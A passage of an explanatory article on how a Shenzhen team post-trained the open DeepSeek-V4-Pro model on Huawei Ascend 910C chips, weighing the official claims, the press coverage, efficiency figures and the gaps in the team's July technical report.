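# The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei Ascend 910C chips

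## The announcement, the model and the chip

In spring 2026, a team in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that anyone can download, and trained it further on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, and the team's training could change them all. Engineers call this full-parameter training. A less demanding method is to freeze the model and train a small set of added weights. Until then, Chinese AI chips had mostly been used to run finished models, and developers of very large models relied on foreign hardware, mainly from the American firm Nvidia, whose sales to China the US government restricts. The Shenzhen government announced the result on 5 June, and the team published a technical report in July.

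### What the government posted

The city of Shenzhen announced the post-training on its social media account, 深圳发布 ("Shenzhen Release"), and Chinese financial sites copied the post within hours. The shortest copy, 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), appeared on the portal Sina's finance pages at 09:54. It lists the participants: the AI training platform team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, and Huawei. They used the AI computing platform of a Shenzhen company, 深智城. This copy gives no performance figures.

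A fuller account, 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), appeared on a stock-market site early that afternoon and gives two figures: the team had reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 30% and had made key training operators 14% more efficient. MFU is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed used for the computation the model itself requires. Operators, or kernels, are small programs that each run one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices, so the 14% gain applies to parts of the computation, not to its overall speed. The government added that all indicators met an "industrial-grade" standard, but didn't name the standard.

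That evening, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the cluster had at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on the South China Morning Post, objected that nobody had disclosed how efficiently the team used its chips. The Chinese copies had already given that figure, but the English coverage left it out. The article also objected, correctly, that there was no comparison with the same job on Nvidia hardware.

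*国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*, a longer text from the same day that the Securities Times (证券时报) republished from the 21st Century Business Herald, contains the claim that the training ran for more than 1,500 steps without an interruption or error. (A step is one round in which the cluster processes a batch of text and then updates the weights once.) Neither of the two Chinese copies above includes this claim. The longer text also has the comparison of inference to a one-way road that Feng quotes from the government's post, so the step count probably comes from the post too, or from material the team handed out with it.

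Four days later, 凤凰网科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), published on the technology pages of the Phoenix news site, gave a more exact account. It reported that the work had taken one month and had involved Huawei's Global Technical Service. MFU had settled at 34.9% and the time per step at 27 seconds. In more than 1,500 steps, the software had not had to skip any updates and no NaN had appeared. A computer returns NaN, "not a number", when a calculation has no valid result, and a single one can spread through a model's weights and ruin them. The 14% gain on operators was relative to the team's own first version.

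At 27 seconds each, 1,500 steps take 11.25 hours, yet the same article reports several days of continuous training without a runaway loss. Both can be true if the early steps were much slower or the team added up several runs, but then the stability claim rests on fairly little training at full speed. Half a day without a fault on a thousand chips is a decent result for a new system, but it is a much weaker test than a large pre-training run, which lasts weeks.

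The claim to be first is narrow too. According to 证券时报, the team said that, as far as public information shows, no third party had previously completed full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a Chinese cluster. "Third party" means someone other than DeepSeek, since Huawei, which makes the chips, was part of the team. The model had been public for six weeks. One of the institute's officials also described the project as a way to teach young engineers every stage of large-model training on a real job.

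### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Most of the model's knowledge of language, code and the world comes from this stage.

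Post-training is all the training after that. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each was trained on example questions with sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is adjusted to make the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behavior on text that the single model had written. The Shenzhen team added a further round, in which it continued next-token training and then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 worked examples of turning a practical problem into mathematics.

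The government's post blurs the distinction between pre-training and post-training. It contrasts running an existing model with full-parameter training "from scratch" (从零), and concludes that Chinese computing power can now take on the training of top models. The Shenzhen team started from weights that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, so it did not train a model from scratch. Feng and Tom's Hardware both distinguished the two stages.

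Even so, the hardware demands of post-training are much closer to those of pre-training than to those of inference. Inference means running a finished model on a user's question. The text passes through the model's layers in one direction, and the chips use the weights, without changing them, to compute a probability for each possible next token. Training starts with the same forward pass, but the chips have to keep the intermediate results or recompute them later. The software then measures the gap between the prediction and the actual next token as a single number, the loss. A backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, a program called the optimizer uses the gradients to change the weights. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so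 training on a text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

Training the model takes much more memory than running it. DeepSeek distributes most of the weights in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight and is enough to run the model. In training, the optimizer must also store values between steps. The team's July report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes using AdamW, a standard optimizer that keeps three additional numbers for every weight: a precise master copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. At the usual four bytes each, these take twelve bytes per weight, in addition to the memory for the working copy of the weight and the gradient itself.

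Post-training the model takes far more hardware than running it. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model on Ascend machines with the open-source program vLLM, lists two servers of eight chips each as enough for a compressed version. The Shenzhen cluster had at least 1,000 chips. A team may add chips partly to finish sooner, but sixteen chips could not hold the numbers the optimizer has to store.

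Training also requires chips to exchange data. The model is too large for one chip, so engineers split it up, and intermediate results pass between the pieces in both directions. Groups of chips that work on different parts of a batch must also combine their gradients before each update, or their copies of the weights would drift apart. This happens at every step, and the whole cluster runs at the pace of its slowest chip. A company that serves a model can run many independent copies, and if one server fails, only the requests on that server suffer. In training, one faulty chip can stop all the others or, worse, corrupt the weights they share without anyone noticing.

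### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek released V4-Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026, together with a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a data page by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, the weights carry the MIT license, which lets anyone use and alter them, so an outside team could do this work without DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't replace the preview with a production version until August, so the Shenzhen run used the preview. DeepSeek placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models of the time on reasoning tests.

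V4-Pro is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts, plus one that every token uses. A small router scores the routed experts for each token and picks six, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule based on the token's identity makes the choice. Only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, are therefore used for each token. This greatly reduces arithmetic but not memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts. Based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, the routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the parameters. When they are spread over many chips, each token's data must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and back, in every layer.

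Two other features of the design set V4-Pro apart from older models, and both made work for the Shenzhen team.

One is its *sparse attention*. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V4-Pro mostly alternates between two kinds of layer. The first compresses the stored record of earlier text fourfold, then consults only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The second compresses the record 128-fold and consults all of it. Both also have the latest 128 tokens available in full.

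DeepSeek reports that when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 did, and 10% of the memory for the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. These figures are for inference on very long texts and do not carry over to training on short ones.

The other feature is *hyper-connections*. An ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, carries one stream of numbers from layer to layer and adds each layer's output to it, whereas V4-Pro carries four streams and updates them by the rule

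new streams = B × old streams + C × F(A × old streams),

where F is the layer, A blends the four streams into its input, C spreads its output back over the four, and B mixes the streams with one another. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when B could take any values, so it allows no negative entries in B and makes every row and every column sum to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes through the layers.

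To get a B of that kind, the software rescales the columns and then the rows of a small matrix, twenty times over. The arithmetic is trivial, but on a chip it can become a long series of tiny operations.

EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had verified, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, its scheme for spreading experts over many processors. Tom's Hardware calls V4-Pro the first DeepSeek model built around Ascend from the outset. The verified scheme is weak evidence for that claim, and it does not show that anyone had trained the full model on Ascend before the Shenzhen team did.

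### The Ascend 910C and the CloudMatrix384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Huawei engineers and the Chinese firm SiliconFlow, is the best public description of the hardware. It calls the chip the Ascend 910, but *SLAI T-Rex* cites the paper for its own 910C system. The chip is a package of two identical dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which share eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 for simpler element-by-element work. During training, an operation that suits neither kind of core leaves most of the chip idle.

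All these cores work in 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16) or in 8-bit integers (INT8). DeepSeek distributes V4-Pro in 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, so anyone training it on this chip must first convert the weights, in practice to BF16, the usual training format.

Zuo and colleagues' description of the hardware doesn't include a peak BF16 speed, but their results allow an estimate. They ran an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, in INT8, and each chip processed 6,688 input tokens per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) of peak speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak INT8 speed of about 1,500 TFLOPS. Their figures for generating text, 1,943 and 1.29, give the same result. Chips of this type normally run BF16 at half their INT8 speed, so the estimate is about 750 TFLOPS per chip.

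In the CloudMatrix384, Huawei joins 384 of these chips and 192 of its Kunpeng processors into what it calls a supernode or SuperPOD. Eight chips and four Kunpengs form a server, or node, and the 48 nodes fill twelve racks. Four more racks hold only network switches. The system's main attraction is its network, called Unified Bus. In most clusters, connections between servers are far slower than connections inside them, and engineers have to divide a model among the chips with that gap in mind. Zuo and colleagues report that in the CloudMatrix384, bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and the delay is less than a millionth of a second longer. This is an advantage for MoE models, which constantly send tokens to experts on distant chips. Traffic between supernodes has to use a separate network.

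Their paper covers only inference. It reports more tokens per unit of peak speed for the 910C than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The 910C is still the weaker chip in absolute terms. Tom's Hardware cites earlier DeepSeek tests in which it delivered about 60% of an H100's inference performance.

Huawei calls its AI processors NPUs, for neural processing units, but authors use the term for two different things. Zuo and colleagues use it for the whole package, of which a supernode has 384. *SLAI T-Rex* lists 64 GB of memory for each "Ascend 910C NPU". The vLLM guide lists 128 GB for each of the eight chips in a server of this generation, so an NPU in *SLAI T-Rex* must be a single die. A chip is therefore the whole package, with 128 GB. The following table sets out the units, with speeds given as multiples of the inferred 750 TFLOPS.

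| Unit | Made up of | Memory | Peak speed in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die ("NPU" in *SLAI T-Rex*) | 24 matrix cores, 48 vector cores | 64 GB | about 375 TFLOPS |
| Ascend 910C chip ("NPU" in Zuo and colleagues) | 2 dies | 128 GB | about 750 TFLOPS |
| Node | 8 chips, 4 Kunpeng processors | about 1 TB | about 6,000 TFLOPS |
| CloudMatrix384 | 48 nodes | about 49 TB | about 288,000 TFLOPS |

It is less certain whether the June count follows the same usage. Feng gives the number as at least 1,000 chips, while the Chinese texts use the term "thousand-card" cluster (千卡), and a team that counts each die as an NPU might also count it as a card. A thousand packages would need at least three supernodes, while a thousand dies would need at least two. Either way, the cluster was larger than one CloudMatrix384, so some training traffic had to cross the network between supernodes.

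### How to calculate MFU

Engineers usually calculate the MFU of a mixture-of-experts model as

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip).

The numerator is the arithmetic the model requires each second. The six is the number of operations per active parameter per token, added across the two passes described above. The forward pass takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because the chip has to compute the weight's gradient and also pass the error signal to the layer below. Only active parameters count, so V4-Pro's figure is 49 billion, not 1.6 trillion.

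That gives 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion operations per token. A chip with a peak of 750 TFLOPS could therefore train on at most about 2,550 tokens a second. At the 34.9% of peak given in the June account, it would train on about 890 a second, or about 24,000 in a 27-second step. These are estimates, since the peak speed is inferred and the team gave no formula with its June figures. Counting dies instead of chips doesn't change the percentage, provided the count and the peak speed refer to the same unit, because twice as many processors at half the speed have the same total peak.

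The formula leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which compares tokens with one another. That arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text, so a team that adds it to the numerator will report a higher MFU for the same run. The formula also excludes repeated work. When memory is short, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recompute them for the backward pass. This keeps the chips busy but adds nothing to the numerator, so it lowers the MFU as much as the same amount of idle time would.

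## Three readings of the result

Shenzhen's city government and the team present the result as proof that Chinese chips can now train top models, and that an outside group can do this without the model's maker. Others accept the result but consider it narrow, because the team only post-trained a model that DeepSeek had already built, probably on Nvidia chips. In June, Tom's Hardware argued that the official announcement deserved little weight because it had so little evidence behind it.

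A failure reported in 2025 is relevant to all three readings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, had run into persistent technical trouble and had gone back to Nvidia, keeping the Ascend chips for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek could not complete a single successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly blamed unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. After that, a finished training run on Ascend chips was news, and people had good reason to check the claim.

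### Chinese chips can now train top models

The government's argument rests on the difference between inference and training. According to 证券时报, the industry had used Chinese chips for inference and small-scale fine-tuning, but no one had been able to do full-parameter training of very large models on them until the Shenzhen team did.

The government draws conclusions of varying strength from this within a single paragraph of its post. In the copy on 新浪财经, one sentence says that the run "accumulated important experience" for third parties who want to train models of this size on Chinese hardware, and that it confirmed Chinese chips can support the training of world-class models. The post then calls the run a trial that showed the technical route to be feasible, which is easier to defend.

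证券时报 also says that the team had to divide the model among a thousand cards, build a monitoring system to catch faults during a long run, and even out the work among the experts. Without that balancing, a router can send too many tokens to a few experts, and the other chips must wait for the ones that hold them. The article says that in post-training the experts exchange dozens of times as much data as an ordinary model does, but it gives no measurement. The experts were not the main reason the run was hard. In the team's own profile of the system before tuning, published in *SLAI T-Rex*, traffic between experts took only 7.6% of the chips' working time, thanks to the fast network. Passing results between successive groups of layers took 19.2%, and combining results and gradients among chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model took 25.2%.

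Some official language is even looser, such as the government's statement, as Feng reports, that the project allowed the model to "self-reflect and adjust". This was ordinary training, and no reflection took place. The post's claim that training multiplies the demand for computation and communication is sound.

DeepSeek did not take part, which matters to this argument. A company that designs a model knows its code and weak points, and can adapt both to suit a chip. If only DeepSeek could train V4-Pro on Ascend chips, that would be of little use to anyone else. The Shenzhen team had Huawei engineers, whom most users would not have. But DeepSeek reportedly had them too when it failed with R2, so their presence alone does not explain the success.

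The account on 凤凰网科技 four days later goes further than the government's post. It describes the run as a reproducible capability that engineers can deliver to users, not a one-off demonstration, and claims that Chinese hardware can adapt a model to an industry quickly and at low cost. As evidence, it says that the work took a month, that the model improved on all four measures the team tested, and that the team had put the smaller V4-Flash through the same stages. It gives no cost figures. Two models trained by one team are also weak evidence that the method is reproducible, since the usual test is whether someone else can repeat it.

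The point about industries may still be the best argument on this side. A logistics company that wants a model for its own scheduling problems can download an open model instead of pre-training one, so it only needs to do the post-training.

*SLAI T-Rex* itself is more restrained and claims only post-training. It argues that the work matters because earlier studies of post-training for very large MoE models mostly relied on software built for Nvidia's chips or for TPUs, Google's AI processors. Ascend chips work differently. An Nvidia chip runs thousands of small threads that can each fetch their own data, while an Ascend core applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time (SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data"). Few researchers had published on training trillion-parameter models with hardware of that kind. The team raised its MFU almost threefold over the open-source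 recipe it began with by changing only the software. That supports the optimistic reading in a way the government's post does not, because it suggests that some of Ascend's poor reputation for training came from immature software and not from the chip. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the open-source recipe was.

### A real result, but a narrow one

Tom's Hardware, the harshest critic of the announcement, also offered a limited reading. It said that if the team did complete the post-training, that is "a genuine result for the platform" and evidence that Chinese chips can handle the part of AI development that Chinese firms have found hardest to move off Nvidia hardware. But it does not show that the chips can pre-train a frontier model, which is more demanding and more expensive.

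Judging by the June figures, the Shenzhen run needed roughly a thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the model. At about 24,000 tokens per chip in each step, a thousand chips would process some 36 billion tokens in 1,500 steps. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on about 900 times as many tokens, 33 trillion, and each token takes roughly the same arithmetic in pre-training and post-training.

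In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China newsletter, around the start of August), Cunningham (2026) explains that the word "training" can mislead here because much of modern post-training is closer to inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the time goes to generating candidate answers on independent copies of the model, and only a small part goes to changing the weights. Supervised fine-tuning and continued training of a full model are harder on the hardware because every step changes the weights across the whole cluster.

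Cunningham was writing about DeepSeek's own use of Huawei chips, not the Shenzhen run. Still, the distinction makes that run look better than the label "post-training" suggests, because the team did continued next-token training and supervised fine-tuning, both of the harder kind. It did no reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used on all its specialist models. Post-training a model on Ascend the way DeepSeek does would require switching constantly between generating answers and updating weights, which the Shenzhen team did not try.

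Cunningham concludes that Huawei hardware could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but that this does not show DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an April newsletter article, states that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, although its introduction says only that the model "probably" relied on them. Baptista reported for Reuters the same month that Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model.

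If Nvidia chips did the rest of the training, the Shenzhen team added a final stage to a model produced mostly on American hardware. That is a fair objection to calling V4-Pro a product of Chinese computing power, but it is weaker evidence about the Ascend 910C. DeepSeek may have used Nvidia chips because it already owned them or because its engineers had written their software for them, and neither reason would show that Ascend chips couldn't do the work. The Chinese news site 36Kr, in a report translated by ChinaTalk, blamed V4's late release partly on moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025.

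The hardware labs choose now is more telling. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs, though both know the Ascend chips well and have strong political reasons to use them. The reason may be that Huawei is further behind in training than in inference. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about three times the inference throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times its training throughput. Cunningham estimates the same training gap between the GB300 and the 910C, a much older chip. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia, while training depends more on arithmetic speed and constant communication across the cluster.

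Before the Shenzhen run, AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article on what V4 meant for Huawei and Nvidia, made a similar distinction in commercial terms, arguing that Nvidia could lose the Chinese inference market but keep its worldwide lead in training. The Shenzhen run barely counts as training.

The narrow reading leaves open whether Chinese chips can pre-train a large model. Cunningham finds it technically feasible that the Chinese delivery company Meituan pre-trained one on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as the company says it did. The narrow reading concerns how much the Shenzhen run proves, and someone can hold it while being quite optimistic about Chinese hardware on other grounds.

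### An announcement without enough evidence

Luke James's article in Tom's Hardware was published in June, before the team released its technical report on 22 July, so he was judging only the government's announcement. He wrote that it lacked benchmarks, the length of the run, a comparison with the same job on Nvidia hardware, and any measure of how efficiently the team had used its thousand chips. He called it one more in "a series of dubious claims" from the Chinese state with nothing to back them up, and noted that DeepSeek had not commented.

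The announcement could be true and still unimpressive in several ways, and each of the missing items would have ruled one out. A cluster can finish a job while wasting nearly all its capacity, so that a thousand chips do the work of fifty. A run can be stable because it is short. Training can change every weight in a model without improving it, or even make it worse. And a job that works on Ascend chips may still cost several times what it would on Nvidia's, so that only someone who couldn't buy Nvidia chips would choose to run it that way. The government had an obvious interest in announcing a success, and the reported failure with R2 gave outsiders some reason to expect that the work had gone less smoothly than the government said.

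James was wrong about one item, since the copy of the post on 金融界 gave an MFU. His complaint still has merit, because all the June numbers came from the people who did the work, and none came with the details an outsider would need to check them.

Other parts of his case are weak. DeepSeek's silence means little, because the work did not need its involvement and the company had no special knowledge of what a team in Shenzhen did. James gives no examples of the earlier dubious claims. He also doesn't quite settle on a view, since he treats the run as evidence of what Chinese chips can do, then dismisses the announcement as unsupported. These positions are consistent only if his praise is conditional on the claim being true.

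### The questions in dispute

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

- What did the team disclose? James objected to an announcement, and a technical report can supply figures that an announcement lacks. But the report comes from the same team, so it also matters whether it contains enough for someone else to check or repeat the work.

- How efficient was the run? Even if two teams calculate MFU in the same way, a large share of a slow chip's peak may be less work than a small share of a fast chip's.

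- Did the training improve the model? A run of 1,500 steps without a fault shows that the cluster works. A falling loss shows that the model fits its training texts better. Neither shows that it has become better at problems it hasn't seen, or that it has kept its other abilities.

- Does the result carry over to pre-training? This is the widest gap between the government and its more sympathetic critics. The chips perform the same basic operations in both stages, which favors the government. Against that, pre-training takes many more chips and runs for much longer.

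- Does it change what US export controls achieve? AI Proem argued after V4's release that the controls, while they restrict Nvidia's business in China, also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips and software. Cunningham thinks that they slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but that they increasingly influence how those developers design models and clusters, and not whether they can build them. A critic who thinks the Shenzhen result is narrow could answer that the controls still bite hardest in pre-training, where a model gets most of its ability.

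## What the July report disclosed and what it left out

The July report, *SLAI T-Rex*, is about seventy pages long. It includes benchmark results and an efficiency figure, which answer two of the four objections that Tom's Hardware raised in June. It doesn't give the length of the V4-Pro run or compare it with a run on Nvidia chips, and it also omits the size of the cluster. The June press coverage contains more information about the run itself than the report does.

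| Item | Public in June | In *SLAI T-Rex* |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | Above 30%, then 34.9% | 34.22%, up from 11.67% |
| Benchmarks | Gains on four measures | Scores for V4-Flash and, in a later version, V4-Pro |
| Length of the V4-Pro run | More than 1,500 steps of 27 seconds | Not given |
| Size of the V4-Pro cluster | At least 1,000 chips | Not given |
| Same job on Nvidia chips | Not given | Not given |

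### Efficiency and benchmarks

The report gives an MFU of 34.22%, which is consistent with the government's June figure of more than 30%. The team reached it by changing how it spread the model across the chips and by rewriting slow kernels. The June account on the Phoenix news site gave a slightly higher figure, 34.9%, and the team doesn't explain the difference. The report's conclusion gives the figure as "up to 34.22%", so it may be a best value rather than an average.

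The team also doesn't give the formula or the peak chip speed it used to calculate the MFU, and it doesn't name the open-source recipe that reached only 11.67% on the same kind of chip. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the MFU or judge how hard that recipe was to beat.

The report's benchmarks mostly test operations research (OR), the mathematics of decisions such as scheduling and routing. V4-Pro's average over four OR tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The report also includes scores on general tests. The team ran all the tests itself.

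V4-Pro gained most on ORGEval, a test that some of the team helped design. It checks whether a model has set up a problem with the right mathematical structure. Zhuohan Wang and colleagues introduced the test in a 2025 paper, and *SLAI T-Rex* shares five of that paper's eleven authors. This isn't improper, and the team says it kept ORGEval's reference answers out of the OR documents it generated for training. Still, results from a group with no stake in the test or the model would be more convincing.

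### Run time, chips and Nvidia

The team doesn't give the number of steps, hours or tokens in the V4-Pro run anywhere in the report or its appendices. The closest figures come from a profile of one training step before tuning, in which the chips spent about 40 seconds on computation and 41 on communication. The team says its changes made training 2.93 times as efficient. Dividing the total of roughly 80 seconds by 2.93 gives about 27 seconds, which is the step time in the Phoenix account. The match suggests that the June and July figures describe the same system, but the comparison is rough because computation and communication can overlap, and the team doesn't explain exactly how it combined the figures from the processors it profiled.

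Estimating the number of chips takes more guesswork. The team divided the model's layers into eight groups and, in the tuned system, split each attention layer between two dies, so one copy of the attention layers occupies sixteen dies. The report doesn't give the number of copies. But each profiled step covered 1,024 sequences of text, and the kernel that computes the main attention gradients ran 224 times. That count would fit a die that holds its share of seven of the model's 61 layers and runs them 32 times per step, which would mean the cluster processes 32 sequences in each round.

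If every copy processed one sequence at a time, there were 32 copies, on 512 dies or 256 chips. With a four-way split of the attention layers, which the team describes as the simple way to make the model fit, the total would be 1,024 dies or 512 chips. The second total would match a "thousand-card" cluster if its owners counted dies as cards. Both totals would be too low if the profile pooled several dies or if the team also divided long texts among dies, so the June count's meaning remains uncertain.

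The July report includes no comparison with Nvidia chips. The team measures its system against its own starting point on Ascend chips, and its rewritten kernels against earlier Ascend versions of the same operations. These comparisons show how much the tuning helped. To compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, someone would have to train the same model on both, with the same batches and text lengths, and publish the time and cost.

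### No settings for V4-Pro

The report doesn't give V4-Pro's sequence length or its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. An appendix has two tables of training settings, but neither is labeled as V4-Pro's. The first covers continued pre-training, the further next-token training on OR documents, and its caption names V4-Flash. It lists sequences of 65,536 tokens and batches of 128 sequences. The second covers fine-tuning and names no model, but its batches of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens match the V4-Flash runs, and it divides the layers into four groups, whereas the V4-Pro system used eight.

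Even for V4-Flash, the reported settings are inconsistent. The main text describes fine-tuning in two stages, first on code-only examples at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, then on the full set at a peak of 0.000001. The table and the main experiments have a peak of 0.000005, five to ten times higher, with no mention of stages. It is unclear whether the two-stage method produced any of the published scores.

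The report also does not fully disclose the mixture of training texts. The team promises to report the exact shares with the training settings, but the continued pre-training table omits the dataset's composition, as its caption notes. Elsewhere the report gives a share of about 75% for OR. An appendix gives a schedule that raises OR from 10% to 40% of the mixture, but does not identify which run used it.

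The report also doesn't explain how the team recovered from hardware faults. The part on continued pre-training refers readers to an earlier section for cluster organization and fault recovery, but that section doesn't cover recovery. Anyone planning to run a thousand chips for weeks would want to know how often chips failed, how the team detected the failures and how much work was lost.

The team probably has most of the missing numbers. One appendix describes a register that links each benchmark score to the weights that produced it and records the software version and how the model was divided for every run. Another describes a dashboard for the loss, the MFU and any NaN values. Publishing the entries for V4-Pro would fill many of these gaps. However, the dashboard may have been planned rather than routinely used, because it took readings every 500 steps and the fine-tuning runs that the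 team compared on V4-Flash lasted only 220 steps.

### Two versions of the report

The abstract of *SLAI T-Rex* that appeared in July on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, gives efficiency figures only for the larger model, V4-Pro, and test scores only for the smaller one, V4-Flash. These results showed that the team could train V4-Pro efficiently and improve V4-Flash, but not whether V4-Pro, the subject of the June announcement, had improved.

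A later version adds V4-Pro's scores. Its abstract gives the rise from 70.16% to 77.33%, and the body has a section on them. But the overview that opens the experiments chapter describes the V4-Flash tests and doesn't mention V4-Pro's scores. The efficiency figures are the same in both abstracts.

The revision also made one score in the abstract less clear. The July text identified V4-Flash's 71.81% as a score for a single attempt at each problem. The later abstract omits that label and puts the figure near V4-Pro's 77.33%, which allows four attempts. V4-Flash averages about 78.9% with four attempts, so a reader comparing the two figures in the abstract would wrongly conclude that the larger model did better after training.

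It is also unclear whether the V4-Pro in the later version is the model that the government announced. The June run used 3,000 fine-tuning examples. According to the report, the team tried sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples on V4-Flash, chose the set of 10,000 and cleaned it, which left 8,881. The team then writes that it fine-tuned V4-Pro by the same method. If that means it used the same set, the published scores come from a second training run, and the June run's effect on the model is undocumented. The Phoenix account did report gains on four measures in June, so the team had tested some version of V4-Pro by then.

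### The stability run

*SLAI T-Rex* doesn't repeat the June claim that V4-Pro had gone through more than 1,500 steps without a skipped update or a NaN. The team writes that it raised V4-Pro's MFU "while maintaining training stability", but shows no loss curve for that model. Under a heading about long-term stability, it shows a fine-tuning run of the smaller V4-Flash instead. The team says it kept only this larger run as representative evidence.

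The run used 128 NPUs across eight nodes. These must be dies, since there are sixteen per node. Each chip has two dies, so V4-Flash ran on 64 chips, a sixth of one CloudMatrix384.

The run lasted 800 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, for a maximum of about a million tokens per step and 839 million overall. The software skipped no steps and produced no NaN values, and the team saved the weights every 200 steps. The loss fell steadily and then leveled off at about 0.079, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 92% for the correct next token.

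The training text was unusually easy to predict, so the low loss is less remarkable than it would be on ordinary text. V4-Flash had generated the 50,000 examples itself, a process called self-distillation. The run also processed 102,400 sequences, so if each held one example, the model trained on the whole set about twice. Although the loss curve was smooth, V4-Flash scored lower than the original model on two of the four OR tests after this training.

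There is good evidence that the training software works for V4-Flash and keeps working for 800 steps. This is much weaker evidence about V4-Pro, because a system of 64 chips fits inside one supernode and doesn't use the slower network between supernodes. It also has far fewer parts that can fail, and the team divided the smaller model among its dies in a different way. The report gives no duration for this run either, so it is hard to assess whether "long-term" in the heading is accurate.

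### Who led the work

The Tom's Hardware headline credits a "Huawei-led team", but the Chinese announcement doesn't support that. The copy on 金融界 puts the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's team first and Huawei last among its three partners. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, a brief that carries the South China Morning Post's headline, describes a team "that includes Huawei Technologies". Tom's Hardware drew on the South China Morning Post, so it may have added the word "led" itself.

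The technical report supports the same conclusion, since only the institute's team signed it. An appendix names 24 core contributors, 37 other contributors and four project leaders: Baotian Hu, Min Zhang, Haizhou Li and Zhiquan Luo. It doesn't list their employers, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 65 work for Huawei or what those people did.

This evidence suggests that the institute led the project and that Huawei was an important partner. Huawei supplied the chips, engineers and MindSpeed-LLM, the training program that the team used to fine-tune V4-Flash.

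### What the team released

The first page of *SLAI T-Rex* has links labeled for models and code. In the conclusion, the team says it is releasing prompt templates, answer-format rules, training-schedule settings, and monitoring code "to support full reproducibility." It also lists the templates and settings for three AI tools that prepared the data. One corrected training examples, another reviewed the corrections, and the third diagnosed programs that failed to run.

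Most of this would help someone build a similar OR model. It would be less useful to someone trying to reach 34.22% on Ascend chips, because the list doesn't include the rewritten kernels. In the later version of the report, their separate release was still only planned. The list also omits AuraKernel, the AI agent the team built to speed up kernels, and the report doesn't identify the language model behind it. Another group could copy the published division of the model among the dies, but it would have to write its own fast kernels from the descriptions.

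*SLAI T-Rex* was Hugging Face's top paper of the day when it appeared. In the first few days, its page there listed no models, datasets or demonstrations that cited it, but that was too little time for another team to find a free Ascend cluster, let alone repeat the training.

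## Fitting 1.6 trillion parameters onto the chips

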